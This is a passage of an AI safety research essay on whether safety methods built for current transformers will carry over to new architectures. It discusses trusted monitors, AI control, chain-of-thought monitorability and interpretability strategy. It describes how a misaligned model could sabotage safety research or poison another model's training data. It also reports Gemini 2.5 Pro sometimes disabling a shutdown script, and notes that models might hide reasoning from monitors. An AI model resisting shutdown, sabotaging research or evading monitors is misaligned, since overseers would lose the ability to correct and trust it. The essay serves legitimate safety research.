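Research on current models can be useful even if none of its methods transfer, because current models will help build and supervise the next ones. If a model is trustworthy, developers can let it write training code, run safety experiments and check another model's work, whatever architecture the other model has.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Empirical Investigations Into AI Monitoring and Red Teaming* describes how a misaligned model that does safety research could sabotage it in ways that are hard to distinguish from incompetence, or slip harmful examples into another system's training data, giving that system a hidden loyalty. Work that stops today's transformers from doing this would also protect a successor with a different design.

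The same agenda includes research on trusted monitors, which are models considered unlikely to scheme that are used to watch more capable ones. A monitor built on a standard transformer could read the code and messages of a looped or hybrid model without access to its internals. But trusted models are usually weaker than the ones they watch. If a new architecture made models much more capable, the old monitor might no longer be able to interpret their output.

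A more helpful assistant could also speed up development of the systems that safety researchers worry about. This objection applies to most research that makes models more reliable, and nobody has measured how the benefit compares with the harm.

In the model, indirect value is an extra amount that doesn't depend on $t$. If the specialised and general methods both make current models more trustworthy, indirect value doesn't affect the choice between them. It strengthens the case for working on current models rather than on theory for systems that don't exist yet.

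### What research groups choose, and their reasons

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has made the clearest recent change of direction. It dropped near-complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal in favour of what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Its researchers now pick a problem that matters for the safety of very capable AI, find a task on current models that gives measurable feedback, and try the simplest methods first.

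The team's reasons were mainly about results. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations, which turned out to be a poor guide to their usefulness. Tests on practical tasks were more informative. For example, the team had predicted that probes built on sparse features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this mostly proved false. The team still finds sparse autoencoders valuable for making unexpected discoveries, but now thinks the field put more effort into them than they justify.

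The team discusses architecture mainly in its replies to objections. Its members expect the first dangerous systems to look roughly like current language models if very powerful AI arrives soon. They say that someone who expects something wildly different should be less enthusiastic about almost all empirical safety work, not just interpretability. They suggest that such people study topics that have stayed relevant for years and across architectures, such as superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting the representations overlap. They concede that much of the field's work transfers poorly and that it is hard to predict which work will transfer well.

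The team didn't choose its approach to reduce architecture risk, but moving from circuits to written reasoning makes a team's work less vulnerable to new forms of attention and more vulnerable to hidden computation. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. The researchers read its chain of thought, guessed that it was confused by conflicting instructions, and made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority. It then always complied. The same investigation would work on a hybrid model because it didn't involve examining attention heads. It might not work on a model with enough recurrent depth to keep its confusion out of the text.

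Critics of the change worry more about lost discoveries than about architecture. One commenter on the team's post argued that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs, and that Newton or Darwin could not have explained beforehand how their theories would change the world. Others replied that most progress comes from many modest improvements. The team accepts that part of the field should do open-ended basic science and calls reverse-engineering "one bet among many", a position roughly consistent with diminishing returns. It thinks basic science already gets more than its share of effort because many researchers enjoy it most.

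Anthropic has kept a more ambitious goal. Amodei wrote that the company aims for interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and described a race between interpretability and the growing intelligence of models. He mentions architecture only in a footnote to the essay, as something developers set in advance, usually some variant of the transformer. The company's goal for alignment assessments didn't mention a change of architecture either. Anthropic retired the assessment goal in October 2026 while it considers which goals are most effective for alignment, so its next priorities are undecided.

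Potts recommends a mix for another reason. Potts argues that someone whose livelihood depended on judging a model's risk should rely on large-scale adversarial testing for now, but also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term. Potts considers it inevitable that behavioural tests will stop working as the stakes rise and models face more adversarial conditions. Architecture risk would suggest a similar mix, but here the method expected to fail is behavioural testing, the more general of the two.

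The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which supports outside research, devotes part of its agenda to AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Control measures include restricting a system's permissions and having other models check its actions, and most would work on any computer program. The agenda also includes measuring and preserving the monitorability of chains of thought, which is much more vulnerable to changes in architecture. The institute argues for that work on the grounds that monitoring is already useful and needs no fundamental breakthrough. In the terms of the model, $v$ is high and developers can benefit from it soon, which can justify the work even if $t$ is low.

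Google DeepMind (2025) has also tried to design AI systems that are easier to understand. Its training method MONA is meant to keep a system's long-term planning understandable to people. If such methods succeed, the systems that researchers have to interpret will not be shaped entirely by those who design for performance.

Some programmes avoid depending on any particular architecture. Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematics about learning in models where many different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour, which includes neural networks of every common design. One of its central results concerns a quantity called free energy. For a solution with average loss $L$ after $n$ training examples, this is approximately

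$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n,$$

where $\lambda$ measures how complex the solution effectively is, and an ideal Bayesian learner favours the solution with the lowest $F$. Suppose a simple solution has $\lambda = 100$ and a complex one has $\lambda = 200$. With 1,000 examples, the complex solution has to reduce the average loss by about 0.69 to be preferred. With a million examples, a reduction of 0.0014 is enough. Learning can therefore switch abruptly from one kind of solution to another as data accumulate, and a safety researcher would like to know when a network is about to do so.

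The formula doesn't refer to attention, so the theory would survive any of the changes discussed here. But researchers have to estimate $\lambda$ again for each network, and developers train networks by gradient descent, which only partly resembles an ideal Bayesian learner. We don't yet know how much the theory will improve safety in practice.

Agent foundations is further removed from present systems. It is the mathematical study of idealised agents, including what it would take for an agent to reason reliably about itself or to accept correction. Its theorems don't assume a neural network, which gives it the highest $t$ of any programme here. Its $v$ is much harder to estimate, because a theorem about an ideal agent may have little relevance to a trained model. The commenter who defended basic science wrote that many of the older researchers who hoped for a fundamental theory of intelligence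 have given up on it. In the model, even if the architecture is certain to change, a method with $t = 1$ and $v = 2$ is worth less than the specialised method, which keeps a value of 3.

Groups rarely give architecture risk as the reason for their priorities. The exceptions are researchers who write about systems beyond language models, who use it to compare projects, and the DeepMind team, which uses it to explain why it isn't yet studying deception in vector-based reasoning. Other groups mostly cite how soon a method will help, whether anyone can measure progress, and whether behavioural tests will remain reliable. They may consider a break with current designs unlikely, or may not have discussed it in public.

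### Practical hedges

Researchers can keep a specialised method and still reduce the risk from a change of architecture. The most informative step is to test the method on a hybrid model as well as a standard transformer. Suppose the test takes a tenth of a project's effort, which lowers $v$ from 10 to 9, and lets the team fix enough problems to raise $t$ from 0.3 to 0.6. The test is then worth doing if the chance of a new architecture is above about 29%. A negative result also helps other researchers see which claims not to rely on.

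Researchers should choose a second model with the architectural change that could break their method. A hybrid is a good test for a method that reads attention, but a chain-of-thought monitor should be tested on a looped transformer, or across models with different opaque serial depths. Few pairs of models at a realistic size differ only in architecture, so an organisation with enough compute could help many teams by training and releasing some.

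Researchers can also state which components a result assumes, because "works on language models" is too vague to plan around. A useful statement for a prompt-injection detector would specify that it needs softmax weights for individual tokens, uses heads chosen separately for each model, and hasn't been tested on layers that merge cache entries. For a probe, the statement would name the layer, the vector the probe reads, and the length of the training prompts. Someone with a new model could then tell within minutes whether the method can run and which part to check first.

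Released code is most valuable if another team, or an AI assistant, can run it on a different network. The release should include the data, the thresholds, the comparison methods, and the procedure that selected the heads or layers as well as the final list. It should also include a test with a known and obvious result, such as steering a model to answer in French. Experiments on hybrids have already failed silently, when fine-tuning tools skipped most of the layers that mix tokens and when software ignored a restored recurrent memory. Such a test would reveal that kind of error before anyone mistook it for a finding about safety.

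Developers know what they plan to build, and they already often train a small, early version of a new design. If a company gives that version to its safety staff, the staff can start rebuilding their tools months before the full model is ready. Outside researchers have to guess $p$ from public information, which is a reason for them to put more of their effort into general methods or into measuring transfer on the open models they can get.
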